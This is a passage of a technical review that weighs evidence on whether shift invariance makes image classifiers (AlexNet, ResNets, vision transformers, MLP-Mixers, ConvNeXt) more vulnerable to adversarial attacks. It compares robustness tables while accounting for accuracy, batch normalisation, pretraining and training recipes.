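| Network | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two equal hidden layers | SGD | 75.12 |
| Fully connected, wide | SGD | 78.63 |
| Fully connected, wide | β-lasso, β = 0 | 82.45 |
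| Fully connected, wide | β-lasso, β = 50 | 85.19 |
| Locally connected | SGD | 85.86 |
| Convolutional, one convolutional layer | SGD | 87.05 |

After training with β-lasso, most units in the first layer of Sparse-MLP responded to a few scattered pixels in one small region. The network had learned local connections, but nothing in the method makes units in different places share weights. Rearranging the pixels of all images in the same way would not change its accuracy. Sparse-MLP is therefore a good example of an accurate classifier without built-in shift invariance, and its consistency of 29.18% confirms that it learned little shift invariance.

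However, β-lasso may itself make a network more robust. In a linear classifier, the sum of the absolute weights determines how far an l-infinity attack can move the score, and β-lasso penalises exactly this sum. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, make the connection precise for linear regression with more weights than training examples and no noise. If the prediction for an example is wrong by r, the worst perturbation raises the squared error to

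(|r| + ε‖θ‖₁)²

where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. They prove that adversarial training with an l-infinity budget is then equivalent to the lasso, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on ‖θ‖₁.

The theorem does not apply directly to Sparse-MLP, which has several layers and is not linear, but a single unit shows the effect of sparse weights. If a unit's weights have a Euclidean length of 1 and k of them are nonzero, their absolute values add up to at most √k. This limit is about 55 for a unit connected to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and 10 for a unit connected to 100 values. Sparsity does not increase the l2 distance in the same way, because that distance depends on the Euclidean length of the weights. Sparse-MLP's results under l2 attacks are therefore better evidence about shift invariance than its results under l-infinity attacks.

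Neyshabur also trained an 18-layer ResNet with β-lasso and found that its accuracy improved at every kernel size tested. Attacking such a ResNet would be an easy control for this effect, because it would show how much robustness the training method provides in a fairly shift-invariant network. The CIFAR-10 result does not depend on Sparse-MLP alone, though, because AlexNet also lost accuracy slowly and was trained the same way as the ResNets.

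### Curves that cross

On SVHN, the ResNets are more accurate without an attack and the fully connected networks are more accurate under strong attacks, so their curves of accuracy against attack budget must cross. Which network counts as more robust therefore depends on the budget and the measure of robustness. The invented numbers below illustrate this, giving the accuracy of two networks, in per cent, at budgets from 0 to 4, and the share of clean accuracy that each network keeps.

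| Budget | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, robust accuracy | 90 | 72 | 45 | 18 | 0 |
| Network B, robust accuracy | 60 | 54 | 42 | 30 | 12 |
| Network A, share kept | 100 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Network B, share kept | 100 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 20 |

A has higher robust accuracy at budgets of 1 and 2, and B has higher robust accuracy at 3 and 4. B keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy at every budget.

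The ranking by median distance to an adversarial image also depends on which images are counted. Among the images that each network classifies correctly, the median is 2 for A and 3 for B, because half of those images are still classified correctly at those budgets. If images that a network already misclassifies are included with a distance of zero, A ranks ahead of B, with a median of about 1.8 against 1.3 (assuming that accuracy falls evenly between the listed budgets).

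Leaving out the misclassified images favours B if the images B classifies correctly are the easy ones. If these 60 images are also the 60 on which A is most robust, A's median distance over them is about 2.6 rather than 2, which removes more than half of B's lead.

A is the better choice for someone who expects only weak attacks or cares about the total number of errors. The 2021 theory concerns how far correctly classified images are from the boundary, so it fits better with the measures that favour B. Even so, a slow loss of accuracy is weak evidence of robustness in a poor classifier. A network that labels every CIFAR-10 image "truck" has 10% accuracy at every budget. AlexNet and Sparse-MLP are far more accurate than that, but part of their advantage at large budgets could arise because they had less accuracy to lose. As on MNIST, masked gradients could also have inflated some of the scores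 at large budgets.

### AlexNet as the only outlier

On ImageNet, the evidence linking shift invariance to vulnerability comes largely from AlexNet. The other networks all have a consistency above 85%, and Singla and colleagues do not report whether the less consistent of these are more robust. AlexNet's robustness is therefore associated with every property that distinguishes it from the other networks, not only its lower consistency.

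AlexNet differs from ResNets in many ways. It has eight layers, while the largest ResNets have more than 100. Its first two layers use filters of 11×11 and 5×5 pixels, and the first has a stride of 4. Later networks mostly use 3×3 filters and reduce the resolution more gradually. AlexNet also lacks residual connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer, and it is much less accurate than ResNets.

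Some of these differences could help explain AlexNet's robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper found that larger filters made ResNets on CIFAR-10 more robust to small perturbations. The large stride could instead reduce robustness, because coarse sampling makes aliasing easier for an attacker to exploit. The evidence on depth is mixed. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) reports that accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 55.6% to 53.7% and then 40.3% as a plain VGG network grew from 8 to 11 and then 13 layers. However, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that deeper ResNets on ImageNet withstood l-infinity attacks slightly better than shallower ones.

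VGG, like AlexNet, flattens its last feature maps instead of using global pooling, yet its consistency on ImageNet is above 85%. The lack of global pooling therefore cannot explain AlexNet's low consistency by itself.

AlexNet's low accuracy may contribute to its consistency score. If a network has accuracy a both before and after a shift, it mislabels a share 1 − a of the images each time, so its consistency is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 95% guarantees a consistency of at least 90%, but AlexNet's accuracy of about 57% guarantees only 14%. A less accurate network also has more images on which it can switch from one wrong label to another.

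A measure that does not depend on the predicted label gives different results. Lee, Yang and Wang (2020), in *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, cut 200 objects out of photographs and placed each at every possible position on a white background. They measured the cosine similarity between the network's output at each position and its output for the object in the centre, which is 1 when the two output vectors point in the same direction. With large objects, the average was 0.955 for AlexNet, 0.961 for ResNet-50 and 0.954 for MobileNetV2, a small network for phones. With small objects, which can move further, the averages were 0.937, 0.949 and 0.935.

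By this measure, AlexNet is only slightly less shift-invariant than ResNet-50 and about level with MobileNetV2. When the comparison starts from a corner, AlexNet falls further behind ResNet-50 (0.889 against 0.921 for small objects in the top left) but stays close to MobileNetV2. Lee and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell from a network's output whether an object was in the left or right half of the picture. It was correct 98.4% of the time for AlexNet and 99.2% for ResNet-50, so global pooling had not removed information about location from ResNet-50's output.

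Cosine similarity can also mislead, because it is high whenever a network's scores follow a similar pattern for all images, even if the differences that decide the label are large. Consistency is closer to what the 2021 theorems assume, which is that all shifts of an image fall in the same class. But how far AlexNet stands apart from the other networks depends on which measure is used, so a claim that relies on AlexNet being exceptional needs support from both.

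### Accuracy as a rival explanation

AlexNet's low accuracy might also explain its robustness directly. Su and colleagues compared 18 ImageNet networks, including AlexNet, two VGG networks, three ResNets, three DenseNets and three MobileNets. They used 1,000 images, left out those that a network already misclassified, and searched for the smallest perturbation that made the network assign each remaining image to a randomly chosen wrong class. They measured l-infinity distances with an iterative attack similar to PGD, and l2 distances with C&W. AlexNet was the most robust of the 18, and NASNet, the most accurate, was among the easiest to fool.

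The researchers fitted a simple formula for the average l-infinity distance:

distance = 0.062 + 0.029 × ln(error)

where error is the share of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. This gives about 0.038 for AlexNet, 0.026 for VGG-16 and 0.011 for NASNet. Halving the error reduces the distance by about 0.02, which is more than half of AlexNet's value. The l2 distances followed the same pattern, as did a statistical estimate of robustness that does not use an attack.

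Su and colleagues suggest that accurate networks are more sensitive because they must make finer distinctions. To tell similar breeds of dog apart, a network has to respond to small details, and an attacker can imitate these with a small perturbation. On this account, the ResNets are easier to fool than AlexNet because they are better classifiers, and shift invariance matters only to the extent that it improves their accuracy.

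The formula is weaker evidence than it looks because Su and colleagues fitted it to only six of the 18 networks. These six form the frontier of accuracy and robustness, meaning that no other network is better than any of them in both respects. Robustness must fall along such a frontier as accuracy rises, so only the shape and steepness of the decline are findings.

Their l2 figures also exaggerate the trend. To compare networks with different input sizes, they divided each l2 distance by the number of pixels, d. Changing every pixel by the same amount gives an l2 distance proportional to √d, so dividing by d gives a result that shrinks as 1/√d. This makes networks with large inputs look less robust, and the most accurate networks tend to have the largest inputs. The l-infinity distances do not have this problem.

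Two small MobileNets show that low accuracy does not make a network robust. One classifies 59.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, close to AlexNet's 56.9%, but Su and colleagues found it more vulnerable than AlexNet by every measure. The other is only 41.5% accurate and was also less robust than AlexNet. Both MobileNets use global pooling, which fits the 2021 claim, but they are also far smaller than AlexNet. The more accurate one has 1.4 million parameters, compared with AlexNet's 60 million.

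The VGG networks offer a closer comparison. VGG-19 has an accuracy of 71.1%, almost the same as the largest MobileNet (70.9%) and Inception-v1 (69.8%), an early network with global pooling. VGG-19, which flattens its feature maps, was more robust than both and is the only one of the three on the frontier. This again agrees with the architectural version of the claim, although VGG-19 has a high consistency and many more parameters than the other two.

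Su and colleagues repeated their experiment on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly and found the same trend, so their results are unlikely to be due to differences in which images each network gets right. Testing every network on the same images removes the advantage that Network B had in the invented example, where it was scored only on easy images.

Accuracy also does not explain the results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where fully connected and convolutional networks had similar clean accuracy but different robustness. In the 2021 comparisons on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, however, the less shift-invariant networks were also less accurate, so we cannot tell from these comparisons whether shift invariance or accuracy explains the difference in robustness. Both explanations could be correct if shift invariance helps a network classify photographs and also moves those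 photographs closer to the decision boundary.

### The objection about batch normalisation

Most modern networks use batch normalisation to make training faster and more stable. For each unit, it subtracts the average value over the current batch of training images and divides by the standard deviation. ResNets normally contain many batch normalisation layers, and the original AlexNet has none. Galloway and colleagues found that these layers alone make networks easier to attack. They suggest that the rescaling discards information about how far apart inputs are.

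The experiments compared networks that differed only in batch normalisation. In an eight-layer VGG network on SVHN, batch normalisation raised clean accuracy from 92.60% to 94.46%. Under 20 steps of PGD, it lowered accuracy from 27.1% to about 10% with an l-infinity budget and from 22.0% to 1.6% with an l2 budget. The accuracy curves with and without batch normalisation therefore cross, as they do for the ResNets and fully connected networks on the same dataset. On CIFAR-10, batch normalisation lowered the accuracy of a VGG network from 52.9% to 35.7% under the l-infinity attack and from 65.6% to 59.7% under the l2 attack.

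Galloway and colleagues also challenge Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' argument that vulnerability grows with image size. When they replaced batch normalisation with weight decay, which penalises large weights, the relationship disappeared. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) builds on their work by proposing a different kind of normalisation to avoid the loss of robustness.

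Singla and colleagues reply that AlexNet is much more robust than even the VGG networks without batch normalisation. We can check this claim against Galloway and colleagues' results for the pretrained PyTorch networks. The table gives top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the percentage of images whose true label is among the network's five highest-ranked labels. The attack is PGD with a maximum l-infinity perturbation of 0.01 on images rescaled to unit variance, or about half a grey level.

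| Network | Clean, without batch norm | Attacked, without batch norm | Clean, with batch norm | Attacked, with batch norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.07 | 39.12 | – | – |
| VGG-11 | 88.63 | 37.12 | 89.81 | 26.12 |
| VGG-13 | 89.25 | 29.16 | 90.37 | 20.63 |
| VGG-16 | 90.38 | 32.81 | 91.52 | 21.96 |
| VGG-19 | 90.88 | 34.19 | 91.84 | 24.49 |
| ResNet-18 | – | – | 88.65 | 31.07 |
| DenseNet-121 | – | – | 91.97 | 34.75 |

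AlexNet is the most robust network here too, so batch normalisation cannot explain the whole difference. It does explain most of AlexNet's lead over VGG-11, which is 13 points when VGG-11 has batch normalisation and two when it does not. AlexNet's advantage is larger when measured by the share of clean accuracy kept, which is 49% for AlexNet, 42% for VGG-11 without batch normalisation and 29% with it. The lead may also grow at larger budgets, where Singla and colleagues found the clearest differences.

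ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 have both batch normalisation and global pooling, yet in the table they kept more accuracy than any VGG network with batch normalisation. This does not fit the claim well, because they should have done worse if global pooling were a major source of vulnerability.

The reply is less relevant to the other two datasets because it relies on a comparison that Singla and colleagues made only on ImageNet. On SVHN, batch normalisation could explain much of the gap between the ResNets and the fully connected networks if only the ResNets used it. On CIFAR-10, Sparse-MLP would be a counterexample if it follows Neyshabur's design, which uses batch normalisation after every layer but the last, because it would then be a robust network with batch normalisation and little shift invariance.

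Another result on CIFAR-10 suggests that batch normalisation is not the only reason ResNets are fragile. Galloway and colleagues trained a 28-layer ResNet using an initialisation that makes batch normalisation unnecessary. Its accuracy under the l-infinity attack was 20.3%, compared with 14.9% for the version with batch normalisation. Both are far below the 35.7% of the VGG network with batch normalisation. Something else about the ResNet must be responsible, but this could be its depth, accuracy or residual connections as well as its shift invariance.

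### Comparing architectures at equal accuracy

The networks in these comparisons had no adversarial training, so each result shows only one of the ways in which an architecture can balance accuracy against robustness. Deng and colleagues propose comparing the whole range. For a given architecture, let α be the average loss on clean images and β the average loss under the worst perturbation within the budget. They train the network to minimise

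ξβ + (1 − ξ)α

for several values of ξ between 0 and 1. When ξ is close to 0 this is nearly ordinary training, and when it is close to 1 it is nearly pure adversarial training. Plotting β against α for all the trained networks gives a curve for the architecture.

A network's position on the accuracy-robustness curve can matter more than its architecture. Adversarial training made Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's ResNet-50 much more robust but somewhat less accurate on clean images. Comparing a normally trained ResNet with a less accurate AlexNet does not show which would be more robust at the same accuracy.

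A fairer test would set ξ separately for each architecture to match their clean accuracies, then attack the networks with AutoAttack. If AlexNet remained more robust, its lower accuracy could no longer be the reason. To test whether shift invariance explains the difference, one could replace AlexNet's flattened feature maps with global average pooling and leave its convolutional layers unchanged, as Alabau-Bosque and colleagues did with VGG-16. Attacking such pairs of networks, with similar numbers of parameters and matched clean accuracy, would test the 2021 claim on photographs much more directly than comparing AlexNet with a ResNet.

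## Comparisons with vision transformers and MLP-Mixers

AlexNet is a poor classifier by today's standards, and its low accuracy may explain why it is hard to attack. Vision transformers (ViTs) and MLP-Mixers allow a better test, because neither is shift-invariant by construction and both can match ResNets on ImageNet. In 2021 several groups found that ViTs were more robust than ResNets, and Singla and colleagues saw this as support for their claim.

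### Which weights the patches share

A ViT cuts the image into square patches. A 224×224-pixel image cut into 16×16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each with 768 colour values. The network multiplies the values of each patch by the same weight matrix to produce a vector, then adds a position encoding, a learned vector that is different for each position in the image.

The patches exchange information through self-attention. From each patch vector, an attention layer computes three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The output for patch i is a weighted average of all the values:

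output_i = Σ a_ij · value_j, with the sum over all patches j

The weight a_ij is large if the query of patch i matches the key of patch j. A small fully connected network then processes each patch vector separately. All these steps use the same learned parameters for every patch, so the network gets information about a patch's position only from the position encodings.

Without position encodings, the order of the patches would not matter, because a sum is the same in any order. A circular shift by 16 pixels only rearranges the patches, so the predicted label would stay the same, as it would if the patches were shuffled at random. Smaller shifts change the contents of every patch. *Alias-Free ViT* points out that cutting an image into patches and applying one matrix to all of them is a convolution with a stride as large as the patch. Patches therefore break shift invariance the same way strides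 do in a ResNet. An ImageNet ResNet usually has five stride-2 steps, so even with circular padding, exact invariance would be guaranteed only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels.

An MLP-Mixer also starts with patches and processes each patch vector with shared weights. It combines information across positions with a fully connected network instead of attention. This network has separate weights for each position, so even a shift by a whole patch can change the output. Of the three designs, the Mixer is the closest to a fully connected network and has the least shift invariance built in.

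### Two transformers and two ResNets

Singla and colleagues ran PGD attacks on two ViTs and two BiT models, which are ResNets with group normalisation instead of batch normalisation. All four had the same pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, and the same fine-tuning on the usual 1,000 classes. Consistency was 83.51% for ViT-B/16 and 78.06% for ViT-B/32 (the last number is the patch size), compared with 87.23% for the 50-layer ResNet and 88.31% for the 101-layer one. The ViTs, which had lower consistency, were much more robust to the attacks.

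This comparison avoids two of the objections to the AlexNet result. None of the ResNets uses batch normalisation, so batch normalisation cannot be why they are fragile. The ViTs are also good classifiers. A ViT-B/16 with this pretraining labels 81.4% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with about 57% for AlexNet.

The comparison covers only four networks, and the two groups differ in size as well as shift invariance. A base-size ViT has about 86 million parameters, while ResNets of these depths have roughly 25 and 45 million. Consistency also varies more between the two ViTs (5.5 points) than between ViT-B/16 and the 50-layer ResNet (3.7 points). If consistency determined robustness, ViT-B/32 should be clearly more robust than ViT-B/16, but Singla and colleagues compare only the ViT group with the ResNet group. They describe the link to shift invariance as a conjecture.

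### Larger tests, with Mixers

Benz and colleagues attacked a wider range of pretrained networks, using images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. The table gives clean accuracy on these images and the success rate of 20-step PGD at different l-infinity budgets, both in per cent. Budgets are in grey levels (0.3 means 0.3/255). The last two columns give the average l2 length of the perturbations that two other attacks found. "1K" marks ViTs trained without ImageNet-21K.

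| Network | Clean | PGD 0.1 | PGD 0.3 | PGD 1 | C&W l2 | DeepFool l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 90.7 | 22.6 | 63.6 | 97.5 | 0.468 | 0.425 |
| ViT-L/16 | 89.3 | 22.8 | 60.1 | 95.8 | 0.459 | 0.548 |
| ViT-B/16, 1K | 85.6 | 29.2 | 68.3 | 96.8 | 0.408 | 0.308 |
| ViT-L/16, 1K | 79.2 | 44.9 | 77.0 | 97.1 | 0.335 | 0.261 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 86.2 | 29.5 | 63.4 | 96.2 | 0.375 | 0.339 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 80.0 | 41.1 | 67.3 | 92.1 | 0.297 | 0.377 |
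| ResNet-18 | 83.7 | 46.1 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 0.302 | 0.237 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.0 | 35.8 | 86.3 | 99.5 | 0.371 | 0.287 |

At a budget of 0.3/255, PGD fooled ResNet-50 on 86.3% of the images, but ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 on only about 63%. In a separate test at this budget on the ImageNet validation images, each ViT and Mixer was more robust than each convolutional network on more than 945 of the 1,000 classes, so the advantage does not come from a few easy categories.

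At 0.1/255 the order partly reverses, and attacks succeed more often against Mixer-L/16 than against ResNet-50 (41.1% against 35.8%). These success rates include images that the network mislabels even without an attack, which make up 20% of the images for Mixer-L/16 and only 7% for ResNet-50. Mixer-L/16 still keeps a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy (74% against 69%). The reversal in success rates is the same crossing of curves as in the comparison of fully connected networks with ResNets on SVHN.

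The l2 results are less favourable to Mixers. The C&W distances for Mixer-B/16 and ResNet-50 are almost identical, at 0.375 and 0.371, but C&W probably missed closer adversarial images, since DeepFool found shorter perturbations for both networks. If we use the smaller of the two distances for each network, Mixer-B/16 is 18% ahead of ResNet-50, Mixer-L/16 is 3% ahead and ViT-B/16 is 48% ahead.

Masked gradients are unlikely to explain this order. At 3/255, PGD succeeded on more than 99% of the images for every network, so the gradients it used were informative. Benz and colleagues also ran an attack that uses only the predicted labels, on 100 images. Its perturbations had an average l2 norm of 3.98 for ViT-B/16, 1.97 for Mixer-B/16 and 1.74 for ResNet-50. These values are much larger because the attack is weaker, but Mixer-B/16 is again only slightly more robust than ResNet-50.

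For Mixers, l-infinity attacks support the 2021 claim, but l2 attacks give it little support. The linear theory for the dots also predicts a larger effect under l-infinity attacks, so this difference alone doesn't count against the claim. The comparison with ViTs is harder to reconcile with it. By that claim, Mixers should be at least as robust as ViTs because they have less shift invariance built in. Instead, they are about as robust under l-infinity attacks and clearly less robust under l2 attacks. Benz and colleagues also found Mixers extremely vulnerable to universal perturbations, single patterns that each make the network misclassify many different images. Lacking built-in shift invariance is evidently not enough to make a network robust.

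### Pretraining

Benz and colleagues note that it is nearly impossible to rule out every factor other than architecture when comparing publicly available models. The table allows a partial check of one such factor, pretraining. Without ImageNet-21K pretraining, the smaller estimate of ViT-B/16's l2 distance falls from 0.425 to 0.308, close to ResNet-50's 0.287. ViT-L/16's falls to 0.261, below ResNet-50's. Much of the transformers' l2 advantage disappears when they train on the same data as the ResNet.

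The advantage shrinks less under l-infinity attacks. At 0.3/255, PGD succeeded on 68.3% of images for the ViT-B/16 trained without the extra data, 18 points lower than for ResNet-50. The two networks have nearly the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test (76.7% and 76.1%), so accuracy cannot explain this gap either.

More pretraining data does not always improve robustness. Benz and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 pretrained on a billion hashtag-labelled images. It was more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50, but PGD attacks at 0.3/255 succeeded slightly more often (90.2% versus 86.3%), and its DeepFool distance was only 0.149. Robustness may depend on the kind of pretraining, or on how the pretraining interacts with the architecture.

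### Training recipes

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argued that earlier comparisons were unfair because transformers and convolutional networks are usually trained with different recipes, and because the transformers were often much larger. They compared DeiT-S, a small ViT with about 22 million parameters, with a ResNet-50 of about 25 million. After 100 epochs of training on ImageNet alone, DeiT-S had a clean accuracy of 76.8% and the ResNet-50 had 76.9%.

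Under AutoAttack with an l-infinity budget of 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%, a gap of about four percentage points. At 4/255, both networks fell to zero. Benz and colleagues used PGD at a budget similar to the smaller one and found that ViT-B/16 without extra pretraining led ResNet-50 by 18 points. The two gaps are not strictly comparable because the attacks and images differ.

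Even the four-point lead may not come from the architecture. At this stage DeiT-S had been trained with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and with strong augmentation that distorts and mixes images, while the ResNet had been trained with neither.

Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially, using a one-step attack with a budget of 4/255. The table shows their ImageNet accuracy (%) at the same budget.

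| Network | Non-linear step | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

The ordinary ResNet was nine points behind the transformer under AutoAttack. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that transformers normally use, removed the whole gap. ReLU's slope jumps at zero, and earlier work had suggested that such jumps weaken adversarial training. The replacement leaves the convolutions, strides and pooling unchanged. If it affects shift invariance at all, it probably raises it slightly, since a smoother function creates fewer high frequencies that can alias. The ResNet therefore probably did not have to become less shift-invariant to match the transformer's robustness.

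The rest of the transformer recipe did not help the ResNet, whose adversarial training collapsed with AdamW and became very unstable with strong augmentation. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with the ResNet's optimiser and without strong augmentation, its accuracy under 100-step PGD fell to 31.9%, about the same as that of the ResNet with ReLU. Either network's accuracy under this attack can therefore change by about eight points through choices that have no obvious connection with shift invariance.

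These experiments address a narrower question than Singla and colleagues did. They show that a ResNet can be as robust as a transformer of the same size after adversarial training, but they do not explain the difference between normally trained networks. To investigate that difference, researchers could train a ResNet and a ViT normally, with the same activation function and augmentation, and attack both at small budgets.

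### The shift invariance that transformers learn

The argument from transformers also assumes that trained transformers are less shift-invariant than trained convolutional networks. The four networks of Singla and colleagues fit that assumption, but it does not hold in general. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measured the translation equivariance of 410 trained classifiers, including convolutional networks, ViTs and Mixers. They found no significant difference between the architectures at equal test accuracy. Many ViTs and Mixers were more equivariant than convolutional networks.

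Their measure uses very small shifts. Let f(t) be the classifier's output when the image moves by a distance t. The error is

average of ‖f′(0)‖² / (number of outputs)

with the average taken over the test images. For a classifier's final output, equivariance amounts to invariance, so a perfectly shift-invariant network has an error of zero. Unlike a test with whole-pixel shifts, this measure registers aliasing in the non-linear steps. Gruver and colleagues saw similar trends when they measured consistency under shifts of up to ten pixels.

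They also traced the error to individual layers. In ViTs and Mixers, the largest part came from the long-stride layer that first divides the image into patches. In convolutional networks, much of it came from downsampling and non-linear steps. The designs share many such components, which helps explain why their errors are similar.

Larger models, more training data and better recipes all reduced the error, usually by more than blur pooling did in a ResNet-50. Some of the effective recipes mix pieces of different images and have no evident link to shifts. The measured invariance therefore depends heavily on training and is hard to predict just from knowing that a network is a transformer. *Alias-Free ViT* reports different consistencies for two unmodified transformers of the same design. The smaller one has an accuracy of 70.4% and a consistency of 83.7% under whole-pixel circular shifts,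 and the larger one has an accuracy of 82.0% and a consistency of 91.4%.

This is a problem for the 2021 claim. ImageNet-21K pretraining made ViT-B/16 more accurate and, judging by the general trend, probably more shift-invariant. It also made the network more robust in every column of the table from Benz and colleagues except PGD at 1/255, where the attack success rates differ by less than a percentage point. If invariance were the main cause of fragility, robustness should have fallen.

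There is even a reason to expect small-shift invariance and robustness to rise together. Moving an image by a tiny distance t changes its pixels by about t·v, where v depends on the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. The derivative in the formula is therefore

f′(0) = J·v

where J contains the gradients of the outputs with respect to the pixels. An attacker looks for the most harmful direction, and v is just one direction among many. A network with small gradients in all directions resists small perturbations and also has a low shift error. The reverse does not follow, because a network can ignore the direction v and be very sensitive to others, as the shift-invariant classifier of the dots is.

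The measure is an imperfect test of the 2021 claim because Gruver and colleagues used reflection to fill the gap at the image border, whereas the theorems concern circular shifts of any size. Learned invariance is also weaker away from the training data. For both transformers and convolutional networks, the error was larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on medical images.

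A cleaner experiment with transformers would be easy to run because the networks already exist. *Alias-Free ViT* includes a version of its larger transformer with adaptive polyphase sampling in the patch layers. This version is 100% consistent under whole-pixel circular shifts and has an accuracy of 81.3%, close to the unmodified network's 82.0%. Attacking both networks with AutoAttack at small pixel budgets would test the effect of invariance with nearly everything else unchanged.

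### Adversarially trained networks on ImageNet

Newer convolutional networks and transformers have become more alike, which changes the comparison between them. ConvNeXt keeps convolution but borrows much of its layout from transformers. Swin is a transformer that resembles a convolutional network: it computes attention within local windows, merges neighbouring patches in deeper layers and encodes the relative positions of patches instead of their absolute positions.

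*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports robust accuracies for 21 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, most of them from the February 2025 RobustBench leaderboard. All figures use the same 1,000 images and an l-infinity budget of 4/255. The table shows a selection in four groups of similar size. "Stem" means that a few convolutional layers with small strides replace the usual division into patches.

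| Network | Type | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, stem | Transformer | 22.8 | 73.4 | 49.5 |
| XCiT-S12 | Transformer | 26.3 | 74.5 | 43.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T, stem | Convolutional | 28.6 | 73.4 | 50.1 |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 44.5 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| XCiT-M12 | Transformer | 46.4 | 75.3 | 47.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S, stem | Convolutional | 50.3 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
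| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.6 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ViT-B, stem | Transformer | 87.1 | 76.8 | 56.0 |
| Swin-B (best of three) | Transformer | 87.8 | 77.6 | 57.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B, stem | Convolutional | 88.8 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| Swin-L (best of three) | Transformer | 196.5 | 79.7 | 62.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 197.8 | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L, stem | Convolutional | 198.1 | 78.1 | 60.5 |

A ConvNeXt has the highest robust accuracy in each of the three smaller groups, and a Swin has the highest in the largest group. ConvNeXt-S leads XCiT-M12, the second-best network in its group, by 6.6 points, but the margin in each of the other groups is less than two points. Swin-L leads the better ConvNeXt-L by 18 images out of 1,000.

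Shift invariance does not predict this order. Reznik and colleagues collected the figures for a study of human and machine categorisation, so the networks' shift invariance has to be inferred from their design. On the 2021 account, the plain ViTs should be the most robust and the ConvNeXts the least, because ConvNeXt has convolution and global pooling while a plain ViT has absolute position encodings. But the ConvNeXts match or beat the plain ViTs in both groups that include the two designs. The closest comparisons are between the networks with a stem, all of which come from one 2023 project. Among these, ConvNeXt leads ViT by 0.6 points at the small size and 2.5 points at the base size. ResNet-101 does poorly, as the 2021 account predicts, but the more robust ConvNeXt-S is also convolutional and similar in size.

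The two base-size ViTs fit the same pattern, as the one with a stem is six points more robust than the one with ordinary patches. Since the patch layer is the largest source of shift error in ViTs, replacing its one long stride with several short ones may well make the network more shift-invariant. But the two models were also trained differently, which could explain the difference by itself.

Training clearly has a large effect on robust accuracy. The study's three Swin-B networks each have 87.8 million parameters, but their robust accuracies are 38.8%, 53.1% and 57.7%. This 19-point spread is larger than any gap between architectures within a size group of the table. ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule than the ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L and ViT-B/16 with ordinary patches. Reznik and colleagues therefore decline to attribute differences between such models to architecture.

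Size is a better predictor of robustness. Among the 17 networks in Reznik and colleagues' additional test group from RobustBench, larger ones tended to have both higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy. Su and colleagues, by contrast, found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness among normally trained networks. Gruver and colleagues did not test whether the link between accuracy and learned invariance holds after adversarial training. If it does, the most robust of the 17 networks are also among the most shift-invariant.

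Convolutional networks also do well when researchers adapt pretrained networks to new tasks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranks combinations of pretrained networks and adversarial fine-tuning methods. Combinations using ConvNeXt-T or ResNet-50, both with adversarial pretraining on ImageNet, take the first four places. A DeiT-S with the same kind of pretraining is 22nd and a ViT-B is 23rd. A larger ConvNeXt is 9th with one fine-tuning method and 24th with another, so here too the method can matter as much as the architecture.

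On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks lead in adversarial robustness by a wide margin. A WideResNet, a ResNet with more channels per layer, is first on the RobustBench leaderboard, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. In the list of downloadable models that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish with *RobustBench*, WideResNets or combinations that include one fill the first 21 places, and the best XCiT transformer is 43rd, with 57.58%.

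Training data accounts for much of that lead. The leading network trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. The list also contains several versions of PreActResNet-18, a small convolutional network, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 58.50%. The best of these trained on 100 million generated images and scores slightly higher than the XCiT. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) likewise links strong results to additional images on CIFAR-10 and to larger models, such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, on ImageNet.
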